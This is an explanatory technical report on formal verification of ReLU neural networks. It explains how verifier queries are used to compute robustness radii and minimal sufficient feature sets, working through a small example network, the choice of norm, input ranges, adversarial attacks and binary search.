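# Computing robustness radii and minimal sufficient feature sets with neural network verifiers

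## The two tasks and the verifier query behind them

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs. Testing checks a trained network on a finite list of inputs, while verification covers every point in a continuous region. It either proves that a property holds throughout the region or finds an input that violates it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied verification to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 nonlinear units each, while dedicated tools at the time could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. They proved, for instance, that the network they checked always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

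Researchers most often check a classifier for robustness, which means that it gives the same prediction for an input and for slightly altered copies of it. One verifier run checks this for one input and one range of alterations. Repeated runs on the same input can be used for two further tasks. The first is to find the robustness radius, which is how large an alteration the prediction withstands. The second is to find a minimal sufficient feature set, a set of input parts that is enough to fix the prediction whatever happens to the rest. This set is an explanation of the prediction, backed by a proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) treats both tasks as families of closely related queries to one verifier.

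### The robustness query

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score (often called a logit) for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The networks here alternate two kinds of layer. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each input, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU is active when its input z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is just a linear function plus a constant, and nearly all the difficulty of verification comes from not knowing which ones are active.

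The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction stays the same while the margin is positive, and a tie counts as a change.

Perturbations need a size. Around an input x, the ball of radius ε contains every input whose features each differ from those of x by at most ε. (This is the ball of the L∞ norm; geometrically it is a box.) A robustness query need not perturb everything, though. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, define it by four ingredients: the network, the input, the radius ε, and the set of features that may move. These are the freed features, each of which may move by up to ε. The others are the fixed features and keep their original values. The question is whether the prediction stays the same over the whole region. A verifier returns one of three answers:

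- **robust**: the verifier has proved that the margin is positive everywhere in the region;
- **counterexample**: the verifier has found an input in the region with a different prediction, and outputs it;
- **undecided**: the verifier has established neither, because time ran out or because its method is too coarse.

Most tools phrase the query as a search for a violation, so they report "robust" as UNSAT (no violation exists), "counterexample" as SAT, and "undecided" as TIMEOUT or UNKNOWN.

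A network with three inputs and two classes is enough to follow everything by hand. Its inputs x1, x2 and x3 lie in [0, 1], and its scores are

score A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.25

score B = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1)

At the point (0.8, 0.9, 0.1), the first ReLU receives 1.2, so score A is 0.95. The second receives −0.1, so score B is 0. The prediction is class A with a margin of 0.95. Suppose x1 stays fixed at 0.8 while x2 and x3 can take any value in [0, 1]. This region contains the input (0.8, 0, 1), where score A is 0.05 and score B is 0.8. The prediction there is B, so the verifier should return "counterexample" for this query.

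### Two tasks made of one query

In the radius task every feature is free and ε varies. The robustness radius ε* is the smallest perturbation size at which the prediction can change; every smaller size is safe. In the notation of Elsaleh and colleagues it is an infimum:

ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has a different prediction }

A finite number of yes-or-no answers usually can't determine a real number exactly, so the practical task is to find two bounds that differ by at most a chosen precision δ. The certified lower bound is a radius at which the verifier has returned "robust", and the upper bound is one at which it has returned a counterexample. The search usually halves the interval between them repeatedly.

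In the feature-set task, ε is fixed and the set of freed features varies. A set S of features is sufficient if holding them at their original values keeps the prediction the same for all values the freed features can take within their allowed range. Elsaleh and colleagues let the freed features take any value in their domain, while Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, restrict them to a ball of radius ε around the input. For features in [0, 1], the first version is the second with ε = 1.

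The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves nothing free to change, but it explains nothing. The goal is therefore a small sufficient set, in one of two senses. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it without losing sufficiency, and smallest if no sufficient set has fewer features. In the example, with freed features ranging over [0, 1], {x1, x3} is sufficient because score B stays at 0 and score A cannot fall below 0.05. It is also minimal, because dropping x3 allows the counterexample above and dropping x1 allows (0, 0, 0.1), where score A is −0.25 and score B is 0. It is not smallest, because {x2} is sufficient by itself, though this takes a little more work to prove.

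Both tasks rely on the fact that if a region is robust, so is every smaller region inside it. Any counterexample in the smaller region would also be in the larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues call the query with tighter constraints a refinement of the looser one, and prove that anything impossible under the looser query is also impossible under its refinement.

For the radius, this means that a network that is robust at ε = 0.3 is also robust at every smaller radius, and a counterexample at ε = 0.6 is also a counterexample at every larger radius. Binary search works because each answer determines the result for a whole range of radii.

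For feature sets, fixing one more feature shrinks the region, so any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, and any subset of an insufficient set is insufficient. Bassan and colleagues call a sufficient set minimal if no single feature can be removed, while Elsaleh and colleagues require that no strict subset is sufficient. The two definitions are equivalent. If some strict subset S′ of S is sufficient, then removing one feature of S that is not in S′ leaves a set that still contains S′ and is therefore sufficient. This means that m queries are enough to check whether a sufficient set of m features is minimal, provided the verifier decides all of them. There is no such shortcut for the smallest sufficient set, because a smaller sufficient set may not be a subset of the one being checked, just as {x2} is not a subset of {x1, x3}.

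### How a verifier settles a query

Testing whether {x2} is sufficient means checking that the network always predicts class A when x2 is held at 0.9 and x1 and x3 range over [0, 1]. Bound propagation handles these infinitely many inputs by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the input limits.

The simplest version computes one interval per neuron. The ReLU in score A receives x1 + 0.4, which lies between 0.4 and 1.4, so it is always active and score A lies between 0.15 and 1.15. The ReLU in score B receives x1 + x3 − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so score B lies between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. This bound is negative, so it does not prove robustness. It does not give a counterexample either, because no input attains it. The calculation sets x1 to 0 to minimize score A but to 1 to maximize score B.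 The verifier must either report "undecided" or refine its analysis.

The verifier can get a tighter bound by carrying formulas instead of plain numbers. Score A is exactly x1 + 0.15 on this region. Score B has a kink, but it never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends of its ReLU's input range, so score B ≤ (x1 + x3)/2. Subtracting leaves a margin of at least 0.15 + (x1 − x3)/2, which is −0.35 in the worst case, x1 = 0 and x3 = 1. Half of x1 has cancelled and the bound is much tighter, though still negative. Linear bounds like these are called CROWN or DeepPoly. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that uses them as its default analysis.

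What remains is the kink itself, and branch-and-bound removes it by splitting the query into two cases:

- If the ReLU in score B is inactive, score B is 0. The margin is x1 + 0.15, which is at least 0.15.
- If it is active, score B is x1 + x3 − 1. The margin is (x1 + 0.15) − (x1 + x3 − 1) = 1.15 − x3, again at least 0.15.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the answer is "robust" and {x2} is a sufficient set. The second case also shows that splitting needs reasonably tight bounds. Plain interval arithmetic would bound the two scores separately and give −0.85 again. The proof works because x1 is kept as a symbol and cancels.

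In the general procedure described by De Palma and colleagues, the verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, which starts with only the original query. It takes a subproblem from the list, looks for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is finished. If not, the verifier splits it in two and adds both halves to the list. The verifier returns "robust" when the list is empty. The splits form a tree, and each branch is a sequence of decisions about which ReLUs are active. A verifier may instead halve the range of an input feature, but De Palma and colleagues find ReLU splits more effective for inputs with many features. Similarly, Marabou's parallel mode by default splits input ranges only when there are ten inputs or fewer.

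Two properties describe how far one can rely on such a program. A verifier is sound if it never returns "robust" when a counterexample exists. Bound propagation is sound by construction as long as its limits enclose every value a neuron can take, because limits that are too wide cost only precision. Katz and colleagues define soundness more strictly and demand that counterexamples be genuine too. That half is easier to live without, since anyone can run the network on the alleged counterexample and look, whereas a false "robust" leaves nothing so simple to inspect. (Actual programs do sometimes give wrong answers.)

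A verifier is complete if it settles every query given enough time. The interval method alone is incomplete because its bound on the query above would stay at −0.85 however long it ran. Branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks because the splitting has to end. Once every ReLU has been decided, each remaining subproblem is a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine exactly whether it has a solution. Katz and colleagues use this argument to prove that their method is complete. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) include a description of the verifier PyRAT, which claims that its bounds always enclose the true outputs and that it reaches a definite result on ReLU networks given enough time. De Palma and colleagues point out that users of complete verifiers routinely impose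 time limits, and that the verifiers are then no longer complete in the strict sense.

### Why one query is already hard

With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues argued that a single query, which asks whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. This is a strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid the explosion for networks in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast algorithm for any one of them would solve them all quickly, and nobody has found one. "Robust" is the "no" answer to the query, and it may have no short certificate.

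Their argument translates another hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three literals, and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes a negated variable as 1 − x. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 it computes

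1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if any of the three literals is 1, and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses it reaches m exactly when all of them are true, so a verifier that could quickly tell whether the output can reach m would quickly solve 3-SAT.

The translation has a gap, because network inputs are real numbers. Set every input to one half and every clause of every formula comes out as 1. Something must force the inputs to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network for this purpose, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it fails: its output falls in the permitted range for every x between 0 and 1, so it excludes nothing. Their replacement uses the distance |x − ½|, which two ReLUs can compute and which equals ½ only at the two ends. (Katz and colleagues repaired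 their own version separately in a later edition.) The claim itself survived, and in a stronger form, since Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with v variables that output is

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. On inputs in [0, 1] it never exceeds v/2, and it reaches v/2 only at an assignment that satisfies the formula.

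This is easily turned into a robustness query. Let y be the score of class B, give class A the constant score v/2, and take the input whose features are all ½, where y is 0 and class A wins by v/2. Let every feature vary by up to ε = ½. Class B can match class A's score somewhere in this region if and only if the formula has a solution. Ordinary robustness queries are therefore hard even on shallow two-class networks.

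NP-completeness also requires a short certificate that a counterexample exists, which can be checked in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange use the list of active and inactive ReLUs instead of the counterexample itself, because they objected that nothing in the original proof limits how many digits a counterexample might need. Given that list, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a matching counterexample exists. The query is therefore solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, so the ReLUs are the source of the difficulty.

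Typical queries are often easier than this worst case. In the example, one of the two ReLUs was active over the entire region, so it needed no split. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, takes advantage of this by delaying splits as long as possible. It keeps a tentative value for every neuron, corrects values that are inconsistent with a ReLU, and splits only on ReLUs that repeatedly need correction. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), delaying splits helps in experiments, though the worst case remains exponential. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) places Reluplex in the same branch-and-bound scheme as other verifiers, with the two phases of a ReLU as the two branches. Computing a radius or a feature set still takes many queries. The standard procedure for finding a minimal set tries to free the features one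 at a time, which takes one query per feature, or 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

### The verifiers in use in 2026

The best source on current tools is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run every verifier on machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and note that the best performers again combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) with branch-and-bound. The main track had 3,373 queries, not all of them about robustness. One of its benchmarks uses the reduction from the hardness proof to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks.

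Some tools propagate shapes other than intervals, such as zonotopes and star sets. A zonotope is a symmetric polytope given by a centre and a list of directions. A star set adds linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction, and can describe the reachable values of a ReLU network exactly. The table lists the top eight tools in order of overall score, with the number of main-track queries each solved.

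| Verifier | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds on GPUs, tightened by gradient ascent, inside branch-and-bound; mixed-integer programming for smaller networks | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | A mix of linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with branch-and-bound on GPUs | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, with splits on input ranges for small problems and on ReLUs for larger networks | 2,679 |
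| NeuralSAT | Search over ReLU phases in the style of a SAT solver, which learns from combinations that fail | 2,637 |
| NNV | A sampling search for counterexamples, then star sets, from coarse to exact | 1,991 |
| CORA | Zonotopes in large GPU batches, with splits on both inputs and neurons | 1,776 |
| Bright | Bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound, for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks | 2,048 |
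| n2v | A Python successor to NNV with star sets, zonotopes and boxes | 1,677 |

Vibecheck, which finished a close second, is unusual among these tools because its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A ninth entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much the splitting helps. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, computes linear bounds, and gives up if these do not suffice. It found 1,007 counterexamples against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the results suggest that simple methods find most counterexamples, and that more complex methods help mainly with proofs.

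Marabou did not take part in the 2026 competition, but Elsaleh and colleagues used it for both tasks in their 2026 experiments, computing robustness radii on images of handwritten digits and minimal sufficient feature sets on traffic signs. It splits on ReLUs, runs bound propagation at every node of the search tree, and uses a linear-programming solver to look for an assignment that satisfies all the ReLU constraints at once. Wu and colleagues report that it came second overall in the 2023 competition and first among the tools that run on CPUs.

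## Stating the query: distance, input range and what counts as a change

Before running any of these tools, the user has to decide how to measure a perturbation, which inputs are valid, what counts as a changed prediction and what counts as a feature. No verifier can check these decisions. If they are wrong, the verifier's result may still be correct, but for a different question from the one the user intended.

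### Distance

The ball in the previous section limits the change in each feature separately. This is one of three common ways to measure a perturbation that changes the features by d₁, …, dₙ:

- the **L∞ norm** is the largest single change, max |dᵢ|;
- the **L2 norm** is the straight-line length, √(Σ dᵢ²);
- the **L1 norm** is the total change, Σ |dᵢ|.

The example has a different radius in each norm, so a radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. At (0.8, 0.9, 0.1), score B is 0 and score A is x1 + x2 − 0.75, so the prediction changes once x1 + x2 has fallen by 0.95. Lowering both features by 0.475 is the smallest way to do this in both L∞ and L2, which gives a radius of 0.475 in L∞ and 0.475 × √2 ≈ 0.672 in L2. In L1 the radius is 0.95, however the drop is divided between the two features. Raising x3 and lowering x2 until score B equals score A would also change the prediction, but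 this takes a larger perturbation in every norm (0.525 in L∞, 0.742 in L2 and 1.05 in L1).

The choice of norm can change which of two classifiers looks more robust. Suppose a second classifier has a margin of 0.9 that depends on a single feature and falls by 1.5 per unit change in that feature. Its radius is 0.6 in all three norms, which is larger than the example's radius in L∞ but smaller in L2 and L1.

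L∞ suits small independent errors in every feature, such as sensor noise. L1 suits large changes to a few features, and L2 lies between the two. L∞ is the cautious choice when the right norm is unclear, because the L∞ ball of radius ε contains the L2 and L1 balls of the same radius, so a certified lower bound in L∞ also holds in the other two norms. A certified L2 radius of ε guarantees a radius of only ε/√n in L∞, where n is the number of features. For a 784-pixel image, that is ε/28.

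L∞ is also the easiest norm for verifiers. Most analyse boxes, in which each input has its own interval, as Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) point out in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*. An L∞ ball is a box, so bound propagation can start from it directly. An L1 ball has flat sides, so a linear program can describe it exactly with one extra variable per feature. An L2 ball is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

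Linear bounds make the other norms less of a problem. If w·x + b is a lower bound on the margin, its minimum over the ball of radius ε around x₀ is

w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the L1 norm of w for an L∞ ball, the L2 norm for an L2 ball and the L∞ norm for an L1 ball. In the example w is (1, 1, 0), so ‖w‖* is 2, √2 or 1, and dividing 0.95 by these numbers gives the three radii again. The formula no longer holds as it stands once the region is also cut off at the limits of the valid range.

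Papers often define these queries more generally than they compute them. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a system that computes minimal sufficient feature sets. It defines these sets for all three norms, but its worked example uses L∞. Elsaleh and colleagues define the radius for any norm and search for it in L∞.

### Input range and units

A ball can extend beyond the valid inputs. For example, if pixel values must lie in [0, 1], a pixel at 0.9 with ε = 0.3 could rise to 1.2. Clipping prevents this by intersecting each feature's interval with its valid range, which gives [0.6, 1] for this pixel.

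Without clipping, a "robust" answer remains valid because the larger region contains the clipped one, but a counterexample may be worthless because it can lie outside the input range. In the example, {x1, x3} is sufficient when x2 ranges over [0, 1]. An unclipped query with ε = 1 also allows x2 = −0.1, where score A is −0.05 and score B is 0, so the set appears insufficient. If the freed features have no limits, only the full set {x1, x2, x3} is sufficient, since any one feature can change the prediction if it moves far enough. The formal definition of Elsaleh and colleagues lets freed features take any real value, although their text refers to the features' domain, so anyone who implements it has to supply the limits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) mention clipping as an optimisation in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which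 describes VeriX+, the successor to VeriX.

Units cause a more dangerous error. Many networks take normalised pixel values, (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data. A raw perturbation of ε then becomes ε/σ at the network's input. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the user wants to test ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. Entering 8/255 as the radius in normalised units tests a raw radius of only 2/255. In the running example, the correct answer at ε = 0.6 is "counterexample", but with the same mistake the verifier would test a raw radius of 0.15 and correctly return "robust" for that smaller region.

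The clipping limits need the same conversion. Colour images often have a different σ for each channel, so a single raw ε becomes three different widths. Adding the normalisation to the network as an affine layer at the front is safer, because the query can then use raw units throughout.

### What counts as a change

The verifier can check whether any other class can win (an untargeted query) or whether one particular class can (a targeted query). Targeted queries make sense when some confusions matter much more than others, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted radii.

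Some systems answer an untargeted query by running a targeted one for each rival class, so a network with ten classes can need nine verifier calls. In VeriX+, Wu and colleagues start with the rival that scores highest at the original input, since it is usually the easiest class to reach, and stop as soon as one call fails to rule out a rival. This saves time only when the prediction can change or the verifier is undecided, because a proof of robustness still has to rule out every rival.

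Both types of query usually start from the predicted class, which may not be the correct one. A large radius around a misclassified input therefore means only that the network gives nearby inputs the same wrong class. For feature sets, Wu and colleagues state that VeriX explains a prediction whether or not it is correct.

The query must also specify whether a tie counts as a change. This report counts it as one, which is consistent with De Palma and colleagues accepting a proof only if the lower bound on the margin is strictly positive. In VeriX+, a change requires a rival to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as no change. In the example, the choice affects only the answer at exactly ε = 0.475, because the margin turns negative immediately beyond it. It matters more when two scores are equal over a whole region, which can easily happen when ReLUs output zero. Without the constant −0.25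 in score A, both scores would be 0 wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 and x1 + x3 ≤ 1. The L∞ radius would then be 0.6 if ties count as changes and 0.65 if they don't. Counting them is more cautious, because the class a program outputs at a tie may depend only on the order in which it lists the classes, and rounding can turn a near-tie into either result.

A regression network outputs a number instead of a class, and almost any perturbation changes it slightly. The query therefore counts the output as changed only when it moves by more than a tolerance τ. This takes two checks, one for outputs too high and one for outputs too low. If score A were the output of a regression network and τ were 0.2, the L∞ radius would be 0.1, because moving x1 and x2 by 0.1 each can shift the score by up to 0.2. The tolerance has to come from the application, for instance from how large a steering error is acceptable.

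### What counts as a feature

For a greyscale image, the natural feature is a pixel. A pixel in a colour image has three values, and one can treat them as three features or as a single feature whose values are freed and fixed together. A 32-by-32 colour image therefore has either 3,072 or 1,024 features. Separate channels can give a more precise explanation, but freeing them one at a time takes three times as many queries, and "the green component of this pixel" is hard for a person to interpret. The choice does not affect the radius, because all the values may change when computing it.

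Larger groups reduce the number of queries further, but they hide which pixels matter, since a group enters the set as a whole even if only one of its pixels matters. Some explanation methods that don't use verification divide an image into segments and select the most important ones. Wu and colleagues argue against this with a handwritten "2". When the image is divided into three segments, the strokes alone seem to determine the prediction, but the VeriX explanation also includes background pixels, apparently because white pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3".

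A feature can also be a semantic change such as brightness, where one number t moves all the pixels together. Suppose t is added to all three inputs of the example, with clipping at 1. No amount of brightening changes the prediction, because the margin never falls below 0.25, its value at (1, 1, 1). But the L∞ ball that contains every brightening up to 0.5 also contains (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), where the network predicts class B. The ball includes this counterexample, which no brightening can produce, because it lets the pixels move independently and in both directions.

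Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that replacing a semantic change with its surrounding ball causes too many such false alarms. They describe an alternative that encodes the change as a new first layer whose only input is t. The verifier then searches only one dimension, but on deep networks with large ranges it often still fails unless it divides the range of t into parts. Their own system, VeeP, predicts how large each part should be. With a 90-minute limit, VeeP certified on average at least 96% of the largest provable range in 29 minutes, while ordinary branch-and-bound reached 74% in 54 minutes.

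### How far freed features may move

A query about a feature set must also specify how far the freed features can vary. Elsaleh and colleagues let them take any value in their domain, while VeriX, VeriX+ and FaVeX (De Palma and colleagues) keep them within ε of the original input.

Using the whole domain as the input range gives the stronger guarantee and avoids having to justify a choice of ε. A set that is sufficient over the whole domain is also sufficient for every ε, though it may no longer be minimal. With a bounded range, the result depends on ε, as the example's minimal sets show. If ε is below the robustness radius, the empty set is already sufficient and explains nothing. Wu and colleagues note that a larger ε is then necessary. For handwritten digits, for instance, De Palma and colleagues used convolutional networks trained to be robust at ε = 0.2 and computed explanations at 0.25.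 For the colour images of CIFAR-10, they used networks trained at 2/255 and computed explanations at 8/255 or 16/255.

The main objection to using the whole domain as the input range is that most of it consists of inputs that never occur. If all but a few pixels of a photograph can take any value, nearly every combination is coloured noise. A feature may then have to stay in the explanation only because some noise pattern would otherwise change the prediction. Wu and colleagues suspect that explanations based on unbounded changes are too coarse to be useful. The problem is serious for images, but much less so for a table with a few columns, where most combinations of values might occur.

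The simplest response is to use a small ε. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a suitable ε can ensure that counterexamples come from the data distribution. That seems optimistic, because even a small ball consists mostly of images with independent noise in every pixel. A small ε does ensure that counterexamples look similar to the original, but the explanation then no longer covers larger changes, including realistic ones such as a shadow across a traffic sign.

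For text, earlier work that VeriX builds on lets each freed word vary only among its k nearest neighbours in meaning. This keeps every replacement close to a real word, but a sentence with several replacements may be nonsense. The guarantee also does not cover the (k+1)th nearest neighbour.

Another reply is to add constraints that exclude impossible inputs. Suppose x2 is never smaller than x3 in practice. Then the counterexample (0.8, 0, 1) from the previous section is impossible, and {x1} is a sufficient set by itself. With x1 held at 0.8, score A is x2 + 0.05 and score B is at most 0.8·x3, so the margin is at least x2 − 0.8·x3 + 0.05, which is at least 0.05 when x2 ≥ x3.

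The constraint has removed x3 from the explanation {x1, x3}, but it links two features, so the query needs a verifier that handles general linear constraints and not only boxes. The user also has to be sure that the constraint is true, because the guarantee does not apply to inputs with x2 < x3. For photographs, nobody can write down a short list of inequalities that separates realistic images from noise. One could instead train a second network to generate realistic images and verify the two networks together, but the verifier then has more ReLUs to handle, and the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

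### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers the use of formal methods. It uses the term "stability" for what this report calls robustness, and it allows two forms of the question. The first is whether the variation stays under a threshold, which is like a single robustness query. The second is "what is the largest stable domain?", which is like the radius task.

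ISO/IEC require clearly defined attributes for the domain, such as the intensity of certain pixels, and recommend bounding them. A stability criterion must specify at least the input values, the output values and the property expected to hold. A fair comparison between two networks requires the same task, domain and objective, which rules out comparing an L∞ radius with an L2 radius. The clauses on stability don't prescribe a norm, a value of ε or a rule for ties, so two assessments can both comply and still report different radii for the same network.

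ISO/IEC also point out that meaningful input values are easier to define when each feature has a meaning of its own, as in air traffic collision avoidance, than when it has none, as with pixels. In a complete statement of the running example, the inputs are all points of [0, 1]³ within L∞ distance ε of (0.8, 0.9, 0.1), in raw units; the outputs are the two scores; and the property is that score A stays strictly above score B.

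## Finding the robustness radius

A complete verifier could find both bounds on ε* by itself, but its calls are expensive, so the usual procedure starts with cheaper tools:

1. An adversarial attack finds a counterexample, whose distance from the original input is the first upper bound.
2. An incomplete verifier proves robustness at some smaller radius, which is the first certified lower bound.
3. A complete verifier closes the gap by binary search.

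Distances are in L∞ unless the text names another norm.

### The upper bound: an attack

An adversarial attack searches for an input close to x with a different prediction. If it finds one, the distance from x to that input is an upper bound on ε*.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change does the most damage. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, describe three of them. The fast gradient method takes one step and moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. The basic iterative method, also known as projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and keeps the input inside the ball throughout. Both need a value of ε in advance, so each run tests a single radius. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for a nearby counterexample directly, by minimising

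distance(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

Here g(x′) is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, or zero if the target class scores highest, and c sets the weight of g(x′) relative to distance.

In the running example, only x1 and x2 affect the margin near the original input. One fast-gradient step with ε = 0.5 lowers both and gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.1). The network assigns this point to class B, so ε* is at most 0.5.

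An attack step with ε = 0.45 fails because it leaves a margin of 0.05. No counterexample exists at that radius, but the failed attack doesn't prove this. A gradient method can get stuck, and a better attack may succeed where an older one failed. Carlini and colleagues recall that researchers broke seven of the defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, although those defences had withstood their inventors' own attacks.

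### The lower bound: an incomplete verifier

Bound propagation without any splitting is the quickest source of a certified lower bound. Over the ball of radius ε, score A is at least 0.95 − 2ε, because x1 and x2 can each fall by ε. Score B is at most 0.1 + ε once ε exceeds 0.2, because x1 then reaches its limit of 1 while x3 can still rise to 0.1 + ε. The margin is therefore at least

(0.95 − 2ε) − (0.1 + ε) = 0.85 − 3ε

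which is positive up to ε = 0.283. Clipping helps here, since the same calculation without it gives 1.05 − 4ε and certifies only 0.262.

Linear bounds do better. The input of the ReLU in score B lies between −0.2 − ε and 0.1 + ε, and the straight line over that range gives a margin of at least

0.95 − 2ε − (0.1 + ε)² / (0.3 + 2ε)

This stays positive up to ε = 0.369, so linear bounds certify about 78% of the true radius of 0.475. Intervals certify about 60% of it.

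Nobody writes down such a formula for a real network. Instead, we run the incomplete verifier at several trial radii and keep the largest one at which it returns "robust". *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen et al., 2020) does this by binary search, lowering the upper end of the interval whenever the verifier fails to prove robustness. This is a sensible way to choose trial radii, but only the lower end of the interval is a proven bound on the robustness radius, because an incomplete verifier can fail to prove robustness even where the network is robust.

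How much an incomplete verifier underestimates the robustness radius depends heavily on the network. Liu and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. They then computed radii for the same inputs using the complete and incomplete modes of the verifier ERAN. The incomplete mode certified between 44% and 100% of the exact radius, excluding inputs for which it certified nothing. A call took less than a second, compared with an average of 11 seconds in the complete mode. On a convolutional network, the incomplete mode certified radii of at most 0.04. Liu and colleagues could not tell how far these were below the exact radii, which they were unable to compute in several days.

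### Closing the gap

The complete verifier now tests the midpoint between the two bounds. "Robust" raises the lower bound to the midpoint and "counterexample" lowers the upper bound to it, so each answer halves the gap. Starting from a lower bound L and an upper bound U, the search reaches a precision of δ after about

log₂((U − L) / δ)

queries, rounded up. With L = 0.283, U = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that is five:

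| Trial ε | Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0.283 | 0.500 |
| 0.392 | robust | 0.392 | 0.500 |
| 0.446 | robust | 0.446 | 0.500 |
| 0.473 | robust | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| 0.486 | counterexample | 0.473 | 0.486 |
| 0.480 | counterexample | 0.473 | 0.480 |

The verifier needs only one split for each "robust" answer. If the ReLU in score B is inactive, the margin is at least 0.95 − 2ε. If it is active, x1 cancels and the margin is at least 1.05 − 2ε. Both are positive for every ε below 0.475, which is the exact radius.

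Without the first two steps, the search would start from the whole range [0, 1] and need seven queries instead of five. The saving is small because each query halves the interval, so a starting interval ten times as wide adds only three or four queries. The queries also differ greatly in difficulty. At ε = 0.392 the smallest margin in the region is 0.167, so fairly crude bounds can still prove it positive. At 0.473 it is 0.004, and on a large network the verifier may have to split many ReLUs before its bounds are that accurate. Most of the time therefore tends to go into the last few queries, close to ε*, which are needed whatever the starting interval.

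Searching with more precision than the application needs is wasteful. An 8-bit image can only change in brightness steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so it is enough to find the largest whole number of steps that the verifier can certify. But the search precision δ also has to be small compared with the radius itself. Liu and colleagues used 0.001, which is fine for the correctly classified inputs of their small MNIST network, where the certified radius averaged 0.023. For the outputs of one strong attack, the average was 0.0009, which is smaller than δ.

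The starting upper bound must also be known to be at least ε*. If the search begins with an arbitrary large number and every query returns "robust", the bounds converge to that number even though ε* may be far above it. When no attack succeeds, one can query the largest meaningful radius, such as ε = 1 for features in [0, 1]. If that region is robust, the prediction never changes within the input range and there is no finite radius to find.

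Elsaleh and colleagues use two refinements that make the search faster and safer. The first sets the upper bound to the counterexample's distance from the original input instead of the trial radius. A verifier queried at ε = 0.486 may return any counterexample in the region, such as (0.32, 0.42, 0.1), which is only 0.48 from the original input. The upper bound then drops to 0.48, making the fifth query in the table unnecessary.

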